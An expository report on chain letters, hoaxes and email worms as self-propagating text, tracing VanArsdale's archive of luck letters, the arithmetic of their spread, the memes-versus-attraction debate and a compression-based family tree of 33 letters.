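# Chain letters, hoaxes and email worms as precedents for self-propagating text

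## How a text can cause its own copying

A self-propagating text is one whose wording helps get it copied and distributed. The most familiar kind is the chain letter, which asks each reader to send copies to several other people. Petitions, appeals on behalf of sick children, false virus warnings and Facebook notices have spread in similar ways. Some email worms (programs that send copies of themselves to other computers) relied on an accompanying message that got people to open them. Folklorists have studied chain letters since at least the 1920s. The subject is of new interest because AI systems now read and write messages too, and wording that gets people to copy a text may or may not have the same effect on AI systems.

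An Ottawa newspaper printed a short chain letter on January 21, 1970. *Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998), which draws on more than 900 dated letters, reprints it. The letter begins "This is a chain letter from Landers" and names as its source a sick girl there who performs miracles. The reader must "copy it seven times and send it to seven people." The letter promises happiness within 48 hours but warns that "whoever breaks the chain will have neither luck nor happiness." Another instruction, "Don't put a stamp on it," is harder to explain.

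In 1966 the American folklorist Alan Dundes listed the parts of such letters. *Remarks on the Historic-Geographic Method and Structuralism in Folklore Studies* (Seljamaa, 2008) gives his list as quoted by a later folklorist, Michael Preston. The parts are an announcement that the letter is a chain letter; an instruction to send copies to a specific number of people, sometimes by a deadline; usually a description of the good things that will happen to those who obey; and typically a warning about what will happen to those who don't. The Ottawa letter has all four.

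The words "usually" and "typically" in Dundes's outline allow for exceptions. Preston thought the outline adequate on the whole but in need of some modification, because chain letters vary a good deal and people pass them on for different reasons. The Ottawa letter offers luck, but others have offered money, a good cause or a place in a record book. The instruction to copy is the part that VanArsdale's definition of a chain letter requires, and the promise and the threat are two ways of getting people to follow it.

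In this report, a host is a person or AI system that receives a text and may pass it on. A variant is a host's copy that differs from the original, whether by accident or on purpose. A lineage is a text together with any ancestors or descendants linked to it by copying. Selection is a change in how common each variant is, caused by hosts copying some more than others.

An instruction to send the letter without a stamp can hinder its spread, because a letter without postage may never arrive. The instruction can still become common if somebody adds an unusually frightening threat to a letter that already contains it, since everyone who obeys the threat also copies the instruction. A feature that becomes common only because it is in the same text as a successful one is a rider. Because of riders, it is risky to assume that every sentence in a widespread letter helped it spread.

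### The arithmetic of spread

Two quantities determine whether a chain letter spreads. One is the number of copies that a complying host sends, which for a fully obedient host equals the copy quota, the number that the letter tells its reader to send. The other is the compliance rate, the share of recipients who send copies as asked. Their product is the reproduction number, the average number of new recipients that each recipient produces:

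reproduction number = copies sent per complying host × compliance rate

A chain letter spreads if each copy leads, on average, to more than one new copy, and dwindles if it leads to fewer. The Ottawa letter asked each recipient to send seven copies, so about one recipient in seven had to comply for the number in circulation to hold steady. A letter that asks for 20 copies needs only one in 20. Asking for more copies therefore helps a letter spread, as long as the extra work doesn't put off too many recipients.

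VanArsdale works through an example with a quota of 20 copies. Of every 100 people who receive the letter, 5 comply, so 100 letters produce 100 more and the reproduction number is 20 × 0.05 = 1.0. Then someone retypes the letter and adds the postscript "Do not send money!" A reader who normally throws chain letters away because she assumes they ask for cash sees the postscript, reads the rest and decides not to risk the bad luck. If the postscript persuades one more person in every 100 to comply, the reproduction number rises to 20 × 0.06 = 1.2.

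Converting this to calendar time requires the generation time, which is the average time between one host receiving a text and the next host receiving it. Good evidence for it comes from a few luck letters from around 1980 that carried long lists of the dates on which people had received them. One list has 72 dates with an average gap of 7.0 days, and another has 34 with an average gap of 7.8. Some hosts probably added no date, so the true figure may be a little under a week.

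At one generation a week, 20 copies of the new variant become 20 × 1.2ⁿ copies after n weeks. The number doubles every ln 2 / ln 1.2 = 3.8 generations, or about 27 days. Only about 2,300 letters are in circulation after six months, but there are some 262,000 after a year and about 26 million after 18 months, enough for 15% of the adults in the United States in 1980. Under what VanArsdale calls the One-in-a-Hundred Rule, a variant that persuades one more person in a hundred can within about two years become the only luck letter still circulating.

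That is a lot to get out of one person in a hundred, and the assumptions deserve a look.

Start with constant compliance. People who have already received similar texts become less willing to comply, an effect known as immunization. They have spent their time and postage once, and their friends may well have seen the letter too. Immunization also explains how a new variant can kill off an old one. Suppose that 10 of every 200 recipients used to comply with the old letter, and that one of those ten now gets the new variant first and throws the old one away. The old letter's reproduction number falls from 1.0 to 0.9, and its circulation halves about every 46 days. A population of 1.3 million letters would shrink to roughly 5,300 in a year and to about two dozen in two. (The real decline would be less regular, since the chance of meeting the new variant first grows as it spreads.)

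The formula also ignores saturation. Ten weeks after reaching 26 million, it gives about 160 million letters a week, nearly one for every American adult, and nothing like that happened. VanArsdale estimates, from one source and a few inquiries, that an average of 1.3 million luck letters were in circulation at any one time between 1970 and 2000. Under the formula, the new variant would reach that level after about 61 weeks and would then have to grow another twentyfold to reach 26 million. The 26 million figure is best read as an illustration of how quickly a small advantage compounds, not as a forecast.

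The calculation also uses averages, which hide the role of luck at the start. If each of the first 20 recipients has a 6% chance of complying, there is a 29% chance that none of them does (0.94 multiplied by itself 20 times). Counting later generations as well, the chance that the improved letter dies out is about two in three. VanArsdale supposes that people make thousands of major changes to chain letters every year and that most never circulate widely enough for a collector to find. Some of those lost letters were presumably better at getting copied than the ones that survived.

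This makes a letter's success hard to explain afterward. If one extra complier in a hundred is enough, the cause may lie in a small group of recipients whom nobody thought to ask about. VanArsdale mentions paranoia and participation in money chain letters as possibilities. Together with riders, this makes a letter's popularity weak evidence about any particular phrase in it.

### Memes, and Sperber's objection

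The best-known theory of texts like these comes from a biologist, Richard Dawkins. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), he proposed that units of culture, which he named memes, spread "from brain to brain" by imitation, much as genes spread from body to body. His examples included tunes and catch-phrases. In a 1983 *Scientific American* column, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter discussed a narrower case, self-replicating sentences. These sentences include an order to repeat them, perhaps with a promise or a threat attached, and so contain most of the elements on Dundes's list. Chain letters were the obvious real-world example. *The 'St Jude' mind virus* (Goodenough and Dawkins, 1994), a letter to *Nature*, compared a luck letter named after St Jude, the patron saint of hopeless causes, to a virus.

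Most researchers who study cultural evolution reject the term "meme", according to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*. The French anthropologist Dan Sperber has made the most important objection to the theory, which is that people don't copy ideas the way genes are copied. Genes replicate with great accuracy, and natural selection depends on that accuracy because an advantage would vanish before it could accumulate if offspring differed wildly from their parents. Human communication is "not a xerox machine", as Sperber (2005) puts it in *An Epidemiology of Representations*. Somebody who watches a friend make a soufflé tries to make a good soufflé, not to reproduce each gesture or the flaws in the result. Likewise, a listener uses a speaker's words as evidence and builds a thought of their own.

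People still recognize Cinderella after centuries of retelling. Sperber (1996), in *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture*, argues that culture stays stable because different people tend to change what they pass on in the same direction. Versions of a story therefore cluster around certain forms, which he calls attractors. A teller who has heard only muddled versions of Cinderella may still restore the wicked stepmother. On this view, exact copying is a special case in which the amount of change is zero.

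The wording of a text can change across a population in two ways. Selection occurs when hosts copy some variants more than others. Attraction occurs when hosts tend to alter the text in the same direction as they copy it, whichever version they received. To see the difference, suppose that one letter in 100 has wording A and the rest have wording B.

- **Selection.** Let A have a reproduction number of 1.2 and B one of 1.0. The ratio of A to B grows by a fifth each generation, and A makes up half of all letters after about 25 generations. If no letter had wording A to begin with, nothing would happen.
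- **Attraction.** Let both wordings spread equally well, but let one copier in ten who receives B turn it into A. Now A makes up half of all letters after seven generations, and it would do so even if no letter had started with A.

The contrast follows a distinction that Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about*, draw from older mathematical models. Unlike individual transformation, selection needs existing variety to work on. They treat the two as ends of a continuum. Choosing a baby's name from those already in use is close to the selection end, and retelling Cinderella is close to the transformation end. Where a given piece of culture falls is an empirical question. Sperber's side has moved some way toward this position. Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, accept that both processes may matter and say the dispute is about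 their relative importance. However, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, argue that convergent changes can produce and maintain culture without either copying or selection.

Chain letters, like baby names, tend to be copied with little change. People copying a letter have the original in front of them, so they hardly rely on memory, and a photocopier removes most of the remaining room for reinterpretation. They also have a motive to be careful. Seljamaa notes that accurate copying is one of the conditions of a chain letter's supposed power, and one letter from 1974 requires "20 copies identical to this one".

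Accuracy alone would not satisfy Sperber, who argues in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that a chain of causes can link very similar items without the later ones having inherited their form from the earlier ones. The resemblance may come from the people in between. *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution* likewise points out that attraction can make transmission very accurate, as when a legend happens to suit the minds of its tellers. Arbitrary details help distinguish copying from attraction. A letter mailed in New Jersey in 1959 and one from Australia in 1997 both include a story about a man who won money and then lost his life in the Philippines. No general feature of human memory would lead two writers, 38 years apart, to invent the same story. The second letter has it because a long line of people copied it.

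VanArsdale never collected two identical luck letters, and some of the differences look like attraction. Copiers in separate lineages dropped the same story, about a man who disbelieved the letter and died, presumably because they found it distasteful. They also misspelled "Philippines" and "receive" in the same ways. A change that recurs in unrelated lineages points to attraction, while one that appears once and whose descendants then displace the other versions points to selection. However, a change that was merely copied along with a successful one leaves the same trace as selection. Chain letters are a good case for testing selection because enough dated copies survive to look for that pattern.

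### Three kinds of carrier

So far the carrier has been a person who copies the text with a pen, a photocopier or the forward button of an email program. The tool affects how accurate the copy is and how long it takes to make, but a person still decides to send the text to others.

The recipient of an email worm decides whether to open an attachment, not whether to pass on the message. In 2000, recipients of the ILOVEYOU worm who clicked on what looked like a love letter started code that mailed further copies to their contacts. The wording only had to get the attachment opened, so the compliance rate becomes the share of recipients who open it, and the number of copies depends on the length of an address book. Generations are also shorter. With a reproduction number of 1.2, the number of new copies doubles every 3.8 generations, however long a generation lasts. If a generation takes an hour,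 the 18 months in VanArsdale's example become a little over three days.

The newest carrier is the AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it read, write and send messages by itself. An agent may receive a text containing instructions and include some or all of that text in what it sends next, even if no human reads the message. It can copy the passage word for word or rephrase it, so Sperber's question about how much of human communication is copied and how much is rebuilt has to be asked again for machines.

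## Luck chain letters on paper, 1905 to 2008

For most of the twentieth century people copied luck letters by hand, by typewriter and later by photocopier. VanArsdale, a mathematician by training (*Before Chain Letters Swept the Internet, They Raised Funds for Orphans*, Smithsonian magazine), began collecting them in 1973, hoping to find an evolutionary sequence. The index to the collection, *The Paper Chain Letter Archive* (VanArsdale, 2015), lists 619 luck letters and smaller numbers of letters that asked for money, charitable gifts or tea towels. According to VanArsdale's notes to the archive, the dates come from postmarks and newspapers where possible. The transcriptions keep the original spelling mistakes.

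The collection is not a random sample, because letters reached it by different routes in different periods. Families kept old postcards, which dealers later sold on eBay. Newspapers often printed chain letters before 1960 and seldom did so afterward. Many recent letters came from folklorists who answered an appeal in June 1995. A letter's wording may also have affected its chance of surviving. The usual letter of the late 1920s included an instruction not to keep it in the house, and 26 of the archive's 28 examples come from newspapers. The counts are therefore poor evidence of whether more luck letters circulated in 1910 or in 1990. They are better evidence that one version replaced another within a few years, if both reached the archive by the same routes.

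### From Letters from Heaven to quotas and deadlines

Texts promised rewards to people who circulated them long before anyone mailed a luck letter. The Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist scripture with a surviving printed copy from 868, promises merit to those who study it and pass it around. The closest forerunners in Europe were the Letters from Heaven, which claimed to be written by God or Jesus. The oldest complete one, in Latin, dates from the end of the sixth century and concerns the observance of Sunday. Saint Boniface called it the "bungling work of a madman or the devil himself." An English version from about 1795, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, promises pardon to anyone who "publisheth it to others" and threatens plagues on anyone who doubts it, and on his children and cattle. Owners also carried such letters as charms against weapons and fire. American newspapers probably printed one popular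 version hundreds of times, some as late as the 1960s.

Most of these letters told the reader to publish the text but gave no number of copies. The copy quota probably entered luck letters from charity appeals, which became common in American mail in 1888. A typical appeal asked for a dime and a few copies. In many appeals, each sender added one to a count at the top, and copying was supposed to stop at a stated maximum. An appeal for used postage stamps for an Australian children's ward had reached number 173 of 180 in 1900 and number 375 of 480 ten years later. Somebody had raised the limit, and the letters that kept the old one had come to an end. This is one of the clearest examples of selection in chain letters, because explaining it requires no theory about what readers found persuasive.

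Repeated exposure was already making recipients resistant to chain letters by 1888, when one complained that a letter was "the third benevolence I have been asked to help in this way."

English-language luck letters began to combine a quota with a deadline around 1905. The earliest American example in the archive is postmarked Leeds, Maine, January 6, 1906, and a French diocese had apparently denounced the same prayer the year before. The reader was to copy it out for nine people, one a day, starting the day it arrived, and could expect "great joy" on or after the ninth day. According to the letter, someone who ignored it had "met with a dreadful accident." The nine days resemble a novena, a nine-day Catholic devotion, and an 1898 prayer to Saint Joseph combines a novena with a request for five copies. Folklorists have usually traced luck letters to the Letters from Heaven instead, but no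 one has found the intermediate letters that would settle the matter.

The 1906 letter named a Bishop Lawrence as its source. Lawrence, the Episcopalian bishop of Massachusetts, denied any part in it and received complaints from all over the world.

### Twelve dominant types

VanArsdale sorts about 90% of the archive's English-language luck letters into twelve types, each probably the most common in the United States for some period.

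| Type | Years it dominated | Letters in archive | Copies requested | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Prayer | 1906–21, 1924 | 166 | 9, sometimes 7 or 10 | A short prayer, copied once a day |
| Good Luck | 1922–23, 1925–26 | 34 | 9, sometimes 4 or 5 | No prayer; a 24-hour deadline |
| Flanders | 1927–31 | 28 | 4 or 5 | An order to get the letter out of the house |
| Prosperity | 1932–35 | 14 | 5, at first 9 | Stories of people who won or lost money |
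| Flanders-Prosperity | 1939–40 | 9 | 5 | Two older letters joined; "Do not send money" |
| Blind13 | 1941 | 17 | 13 | A scoffer's daughter goes blind |
| Luck of London | 1942–44 | 9 | 5 | London in place of Flanders |
| Chain of Good Luck | 1949 | 8 | 12 | A detective's sudden death |
| Luck by Mail | 1950–64 | 31 | 5 | Luck that will arrive by mail |
| Death20 | 1968–73 | 18 | 20 | A general's death and a much higher quota |
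| Lottery-Death | 1974–75 | 13 | 24 and 20 | A Latin American letter above Death20 |
| Death-Lottery | 1977–2005 | 181 | 20 | The same two letters in reverse order |

Ten of the twelve types form a single stream of copying that VanArsdale calls the mainline. The other two, Blind13 and the Chain of Good Luck, came from elsewhere. Several types are identified from only eight or nine letters. The sharp breaks between types may be partly an illusion, since a random simulation of copying might produce similar bursts.

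Some of the changes began as mistakes. Ancient Prayer told people to copy the text for nine days "starting the day received." By October 1910 a postcard had "stating" instead of "starting", and its sender followed the altered instruction by writing down a date. Postcards with both the error and a date soon became common. VanArsdale suggests that the date reminded readers that time was running out, whereas people with undated cards could put off copying them until the deadline had passed without harm. This is plausible, but the error may equally have been copied along without helping the cards spread.

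There is a better case that the phrase "Do not send money," which first appears on a letter from 1939, helped luck letters spread. Four years earlier, Send-a-Dime, a chain letter that asked for cash, had flooded the mail until people tired of it. Its author had modeled it on the Prosperity luck letter, so the two looked alike, and people who were sick of one presumably threw away both. Denying that a luck letter was a chain letter would have helped little, because money letters often included the same denial. With an instruction not to send money, readers could see at a glance what kind of letter it was. Nearly every American luck letter since has included the phrase. Its persistence alone would be weak evidence, but it also appeared soon after the problem it could solve. Senders of some Mexican luck letters taped a small coin to the page, which may have been another solution to the same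 problem.

Other phrases influenced who received the copies. Early letters asked readers to write to friends. From 1922 they asked readers to choose people "whom you wish good luck," and by 1959 "friends you think need good luck." A reader who takes that literally will pick someone who is ill or out of work, and such a person may be less willing to risk ignoring a threat. By 1979 "friends" had become "people," which also helped the letters spread, since a quota of 20 exceeds the number of friends many people have.

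From about 1910 most letters also included a claim that they were going all over the world, or had already been around it several times. VanArsdale thinks this claim led people to mail copies to distant places, where fewer recipients had seen the letter before, and he compares it to the parachutes on some seeds. At least one writer encouraged distant mailing deliberately. By 1905 a charity letter that had passed through 209 generations included advice, absent from a 1901 copy, to send one copy to a nearby friend and the others "as far away as possible." But nobody has traced where the luck letters went, and the claim of worldwide travel may simply have made them look respectable.

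### Testimonials and the letter of 1959

Almost all luck letters since the early 1930s contain testimonials, short stories about people who obeyed the letter or broke the chain. They follow a few patterns:

- **Win.** "General Patton received $1,600 after receiving it," according to a letter from 1952. In some versions the winner has sent the copies first. A letter of 1949 has Franklin Roosevelt winning his third term 52 hours after mailing his.
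- **Lose.** Mr. Nevin "broke the chain and lost everything he had" (1939).
- **Win-lose.** Dr. Anderson "won $25,000 but lost it because he broke the chain" (1944).
- **Lose-win.** An office employee forgets the letter and loses his job. He then sends 20 copies and finds a better one (1974).

A reversal is harder to dismiss as coincidence than a simple win or loss, because the person's luck appears to change twice in response to the letter. The patterns also suit different readers. Someone who has had a good week may worry about losing what they gained, while someone who missed the deadline and then had a bad week learns that it isn't too late. The letters were also vague about how strictly people had to obey. VanArsdale has found none that threatens a person for sending fewer copies than the quota.

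All this is inferred from the letters' wording. VanArsdale asked acquaintances about chain letters and used a few press interviews, but did no systematic interviewing. People who send such letters are often reluctant to admit it.

Some testimonials may have begun as true stories. Once a letter has reached most of a town, anyone who has an accident there has probably broken the chain, and neighbors may connect the two. Even the most lurid story, about a man who threw the letter away in disbelief and died nine days later, could be expected to happen many times by chance. VanArsdale assumes that a quarter of a billion English-speaking adults each discarded six luck letters in disbelief over 25 years, for a total of 1.5 billion discards. The American death rate in 1999 was 877 per 100,000 a year, so the chance of dying on any given day was about 0.000024. At that rate, about 36,000 people would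 have died on exactly the ninth day by chance alone. The six discards are a guess extrapolated from American experience, but even if the figure is ten times too high, there would still be about 3,600 true stories like this one.

In 1959 someone mailed a luck letter from Bloomsbury, New Jersey, to a doctor in Michigan. Most of its text came from the Luck by Mail letters of the time, but the quota had risen from five copies to 20, and there was a new story about a recipient who won money and then died. General Walsh, in the Philippines, "lost his life 6 days after receiving his copy" because he "failed to circulate the prayer." The $665,000 he had first received comes up only afterward, followed immediately by a polite request for 20 copies.

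The general's story was the first death threat in the mainline, though only an implied one. The higher quota let the letter survive on a quarter of the old compliance rate. The two changes may have reinforced each other, because one or two of every 20 recipients are likely to have some good luck within the week, and the story is aimed at them. Every later letter of this type has both the story and the quota, and no letter in the archive has only one, so there is no way to tell which helped the letter more.

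The One-in-a-Hundred Rule predicts that a better letter will displace its rivals in about two years, but Luck by Mail remained the most common type until 1964, and the new 20-copy letter led only from 1968. VanArsdale suggests that the two circulated among different people, the five-copy letter among those who had once played money chains and the 20-copy letter among office workers and professionals. The Bloomsbury letter came in a hospital envelope, and its last two signers were apparently doctors, who might have had secretaries. Photocopiers may also explain the delay. Xerox introduced its first plain-paper machine in 1959, too late to explain the quota of 20 but early enough to make it easier to meet over the following decade.

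### Two letters on one page

Around 1973 somebody in North America put two complete chain letters, Death20 and one that had probably come from South America, on a single sheet. The second letter, which no one has found in English on its own, required 24 copies, a number that may have begun as a misplaced 24-hour deadline. It added the stories of the man who lost his job, the unbeliever who died on the ninth day, and Constantine Diso, who had his secretary make 24 copies and won $2 million in a lottery. The Diso story was timely because state lotteries were spreading in the United States, and its boss and secretary suited a letter that people were copying at work.

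Someone who had received both letters at once may have first combined them to save on photocopying. The combined letter gave both the Netherlands and Venezuela as its origin, and early versions with the Latin American letter on top called for 24 copies in one half and 20 in the other.

That version, Lottery-Death, also told many readers to write certain initials on the envelope instead of using a stamp, much as the Ottawa letter of 1970 told them to leave the stamp off. VanArsdale guesses that the initials were originally F.M.B.H., for "Free Matter for the Blind and Handicapped," a real postal exemption that someone had abused to mail chain letters without postage. Later copiers did not know what the initials meant and garbled them. Because they put no return address on the envelope, they never found out whether their copies had arrived.

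The archive has 13 Lottery-Death letters from 1974 and 1975 and only four Death-Lottery letters, which have the halves in the opposite order. Lottery-Death is absent from the archive after 1975, while Death-Lottery outlasted every other type. The list of senders may explain the difference. Every Lottery-Death letter in the archive has a list, which had to be updated with each copy. By 1977 some Death-Lottery letters had no list, so a reader could photocopy them unchanged.

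### The "It Works" takeover

In May 1979 an anonymous sender mailed VanArsdale a Death-Lottery letter with a new ending. The ending usually reads "Do not send money. Please do not ignore this. It works." The archive's counts for the following years are lopsided.

| Years | Death20 | Lottery-Death | Death-Lottery, other | Death-Lottery, "It Works" family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | 1 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
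| 1976–77 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1978–79 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1980–81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1982–83 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 1984–2005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 138 |

A few of the later letters lack part of the postscript. VanArsdale counts them as descendants of the 1979 letter because they share its other oddities, such as the remark that "fate has no price on it," which two people are unlikely to have invented separately.

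Lottery-Death had already vanished from the archive before the postscript appeared, so "It Works" cannot have caused its disappearance. The new family replaced other Death-Lottery letters, of which only seven survive from 1976 to 1979. The evidence for the takeover itself is stronger. If a fifth of the letters in circulation between 1980 and 1983 had come from outside the family, a random sample of 22 would have had less than a 1% chance of missing them all (0.8^22 ≈ 0.007). The archive is not a random sample, but 138 more letters from the next two decades also support the takeover.

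It is much less clear that the postscript was responsible. The postscript was well placed, since people often look at the bottom of a letter to see who sent it, and it ended with a friendly endorsement. But the same letters contained another new phrase. Earlier versions promised good luck within four days of receiving the letter, and the 1979 letter added "provided you in turn send it back out."

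The old wording presented the letter as a charm that brought luck to whoever received it, so a reader who had no luck in four days might reasonably feel no obligation to copy it. In the new wording, the recipient had to copy the letter before the luck would come. Either change could have persuaded the one extra recipient in a hundred needed for the new version to take over.

VanArsdale looked for letters with only one of the two features. A letter from 1982 has the new condition but lacks most of the postscript, and no similar letter turns up again, which counts slightly against the condition. By contrast, a version without the words "It works" did well in the 1990s, although it had also gained a popular new title. When people moved the letter to the internet, they soon dropped the postscript but kept the condition, and the letter kept spreading. VanArsdale concludes that it is nearly impossible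 to say which change increased compliance more.

### What happened to the wording after 1980

Another takeover in this family began in 1983, when two new titles appeared on letters whose text was otherwise almost the same: "Kiss someone you love when you get this letter and make magic" and "With love all things are possible." The archive has ten letters with older, biblical titles from 1981 to 1983 but none from 1984 to 1986, when it has nine with the Kiss title and 15 with the Love title. The two new titles then coexisted for more than a decade, perhaps because they appealed to different people. VanArsdale wonders whether teenagers used the Kiss letter to flirt.

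Smaller changes spread along with larger ones. General Walsh, by now called Gene Welch, had originally lost his life in the Philippines. In a letter from 1975, he lost his wife. That version spread little until the two new titles happened to be added to a text containing it, after which it was in every mainline letter. A threat to one's family may be more frightening than a threat to oneself, but the error did not take over when it appeared in 1975. In many later letters the wife dies after 51 days instead of six, almost certainly because somebody misread a smudged "six."

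The name of the unbeliever who died on the ninth day changed even more. He was Zarin Berrachille in 1973, then Zarin Borracbilt, Brian Barbialle and Dalin Nairchild. In 1983 he became Dalan Fairchild, and after that the surname mostly stayed the same while the first name changed to Dallas, Darlene and Karen. "Fairchild" is a familiar name made of two common words, so a copier who can read only half of it can supply the rest. Sperber would call this attraction, since people working from different smudges arrive at the same spelling. Attraction explains why the name stayed intact, but it became common because it was in the letter that acquired the Kiss and Love titles. If that letter had named Zarin Rurreasville, another early version, that name would also have spread widely until copying errors changed it.

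Fading was an obstacle for photocopied letters. In VanArsdale's trials, a page lost much of its legibility after about 15 rounds of photocopying, which at one generation a week takes less than four months. In 1988 a new story appeared on a Love letter, in which a young woman in California receives a copy that is "faded and barely readable," means to retype it and puts it aside. She then has various troubles, including expensive car repairs. She finally retypes the letter and gets a new car.

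Love letters without the story fell from 15 in 1984–86 to two in 1987–89 and one in 1990–92, while those with it rose from none to three to 24. The story may have helped by getting people to make fresh, readable copies. A letter from 1995 offers some support for this, as it lists 20 dates on which people had supposedly retyped it, ten of them in 1992. But when VanArsdale compared the print quality of letters with and without the story, the sample was too small to show anything. The car in the story may have mattered more than the typing, because many people who keep a letter for a few weeks will have car trouble, and many would like a new car.

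During the 1990s people began putting both titles on one letter. This is horizontal transfer, in which a copier adds wording from a second text to the one being copied. VanArsdale identifies at least five separate occasions when this happened, and the resulting letters and their descendants make up 15 of the 28 Death-Lottery letters from 1996 and 1997. Letters with both titles might have become the next dominant type, but soon few luck chain letters were circulating on paper.

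### The collapse

The archive has 20 mainline letters from 1996, nine from 1997 and one from 1998. Over the next ten years it gained seven.

Part of the drop in the counts is due to how the letters were collected. The appeal to folklorists in June 1995 raised the counts for that year and the next, and VanArsdale searched less after 1997. He argues that if the letters had still circulated at even a tenth of the earlier level, he would have found many more. That seems fair for the years after 2000, when he was still asking for examples and received hardly any, but the exact speed of the decline remains uncertain.

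VanArsdale (1995) predicted this collapse in *Extinction of paper luck chains*, a message to a folklore mailing list. He expected luck letters to disappear from the American mail by 2000 because email would immunize children against them. Children were getting email before they got any paper mail, so they would first see chain letters on a screen and be less willing to copy one that arrived on paper. A more persuasive paper letter would help only briefly, because someone would put it online too.

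Looking back, VanArsdale gives two further reasons. People who wanted to comply could now send the text by email, which was far cheaper than mailing 20 letters, so paper letters lost the people most willing to copy them as well as their newest readers. And anyone who searched the web for a phrase from the letter would find unkind remarks about chain letters. The timing fits email better than search engines, because Google, his main example, was founded only in 1998, when the count was already down to one. His prediction came before the fall, which makes it more impressive than an explanation found afterward, but it does not show whether email made people tired of chain letters or just gave them an easier way to comply.

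The last letter in the archive, "The Financial Blessings Letter," dates from 2008. It keeps most of the old stories but leaves out the unbeliever's death, and it promises that God will send money to those who copy it.

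## The family tree of 33 chain letters

VanArsdale worked out which luck letters descended from which by reading them and comparing their details. In *Chain Letters and Evolutionary Histories*, Bennett, Li and Ma (2003) instead used a computer program that had no information about what the words meant. Biologists use similar programs to infer the family trees of species from their genes. A luck letter of about 2,000 characters is roughly as long as a gene, and anyone can read the letters and judge whether the resulting tree makes sense. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, had collected them as a hobby between 1980 and 1995, and mentioned them to the computer scientist Ming Li on a hike in Hong Kong.

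All 33 letters are in English and belong to VanArsdale's Death-Lottery type, but they have 15 different titles, 23 names for the office employee who loses his job and 25 names for the letter's supposed author. Nearly all are faded photocopies of typed pages. Bennett and his coauthors infer that changes came in bursts, whenever somebody retyped a faded copy and made new mistakes. For three of the letters, Bennett received a second copy within a few months.

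The researchers typed each letter into a computer as a single string of lower-case characters, leaving out dates, marginal notes and line breaks.

### Measuring relatedness by compression

They first tried multiple alignment, a standard method in genetics, which lines up as many matching passages as it can and measures how well each pair of texts agrees. It finds only matches that come in the same order in both texts. If one letter has passages A, B, C and D and another has A, C, B and D, the program can match B or C but not both, so it treats a moved sentence as a rewritten one. This caused errors with two letters, L12 and L26, whose sentences were in a different order.

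Leaving them out didn't solve the problem. The new tree showed L6, L7 and L13 as close relatives, though they had little in common except that they were short. Short letters have fewer places to differ, so a simple count of differences makes them look alike.

The replacement relied on file compression. A program such as zip shrinks a file by storing a repeated phrase once and pointing back to it afterward. If two letters share a lot of wording, compressing them together takes much less space than compressing them separately, and the space saved is a measure of what they share. Dividing it by the size of the joint file gives the proportion of the pair's combined information that is in both letters:

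relatedness = (size of A compressed + size of B compressed − size of both compressed together) ÷ size of both compressed together

If the letters have nothing in common, the joint file is as big as the two separate files combined, so the top line is zero and so is the score. If they are identical, the joint file needs to be only as big as one of them. The top line then also equals the size of one file, and the score is 1. (A real program gets slightly less than 1, because it has to store the instruction to repeat the text.)

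In an invented example, letter A compresses to 900 bytes, letter B to 950, and the two together to 1,100. Compressing them together saves 900 + 950 − 1,100 = 750 bytes, so their relatedness is 750 ÷ 1,100 = 0.68.

The formula also accounts for length, so the same difference lowers the score more for short letters than for long ones. Suppose that each letter in a pair contains 100 bytes of information that the other lacks. If both letters compress to 900 bytes, the joint file is 1,000 bytes and the score is 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.8. If both compress to 400 bytes, the joint file is 500 bytes and the score is 300 ÷ 500 = 0.6. A moved sentence adds very little to the joint file, since the compressor can point back to it wherever it is.

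The score depends on the compressor. An ideal one would find every regularity in a text, and the size of its output would be the text's Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general. Bennett and his coauthors used GenCompress, a program designed for DNA. They say it works well on the letters, but don't compare it with other programs. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) describes a later test of 25 compressors on six sets of biological data, in which GenCompress was among the best for DNA and PPMd among the best for general data. A general-purpose compressor might therefore have suited English prose better.

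### From scores to a tree

The 33 letters make 528 pairs, each with its own score. According to *Phylogeny*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, the researchers built the tree from the pairwise distances by neighbor joining. The program finds two letters that are close to each other relative to their distances from the rest, and joins them at a hypothetical ancestor. It then estimates how far the ancestor is from each remaining letter. For example, if the two letters are 0.2 apart, and a third is 0.5 from one and 0.6 from the other, the third is (0.5 + 0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.45 from their ancestor. The program replaces the pair with the ancestor and repeats until it has connected all the letters.

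A tree made this way has no direction, so it may show that two groups of letters are neighbors but not which is older. Biologists often settle this by adding a distant relative, and Bennett and his coauthors used a chicken for a tree of 18 mammals. The chain letters had no such relative. The researchers put the root near L15 because its date was close to the beginning of the collecting period. Most of the letters were undated. Placing the root was the main human decision in the procedure, and any claim that one wording turned into another depends on it.

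### What changed and what stayed the same

The resulting tree was close to what biologists call a perfect phylogeny, in which letters that share a feature are always grouped together, so each change could have happened just once. For example, the letters that name St. Jude are all on one branch.

This check is not fully independent, because the features are part of the text that the program compressed. If ten letters share a long title, the title will help to group them. Agreement on tiny details is stronger evidence. VanArsdale, who examined the 33 letters, points out that L16, L24 and L27 all have George Welch where most of their relatives have Gene Welch. Of these three, only L16 has "South Africa" instead of "South America." On the tree, L24 and L27 are each other's closest relatives, and L16 is the next closest.

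The tree also changed VanArsdale's mind about the Kiss and Love letters. He had thought they did not descend from letters headed by a verse from Matthew, but when he rechecked the details, he found the tree's arrangement reasonable. Some of the letters with the verse already had the phrase "and see what happens" after the request for 20 copies, and the later letters kept it.

Bennett and his coauthors judged the letters with religious titles to be the oldest, partly because names varied most among them. Photocopiers were scarcer when these letters circulated, so people retyped them more often. The two oldest of the 14 dated letters, L4 and L15, are both in this part of the tree, but L15 is limited evidence because the researchers had already used it to place the root.

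Unfamiliar names and sums of money changed the most. The office employee's surname appears as Dadditt, Babbit, Craduit, Dodds and Depot, and the money that General Walsh received before the disaster ranges from $1,755 to $7,775,000. The misfortunes of people who broke the chain changed less, and the parts needed for the letter to spread did not change at all. Bennett and his coauthors compare this to enzymes, whose active sites hardly change while the rest of the molecule drifts.

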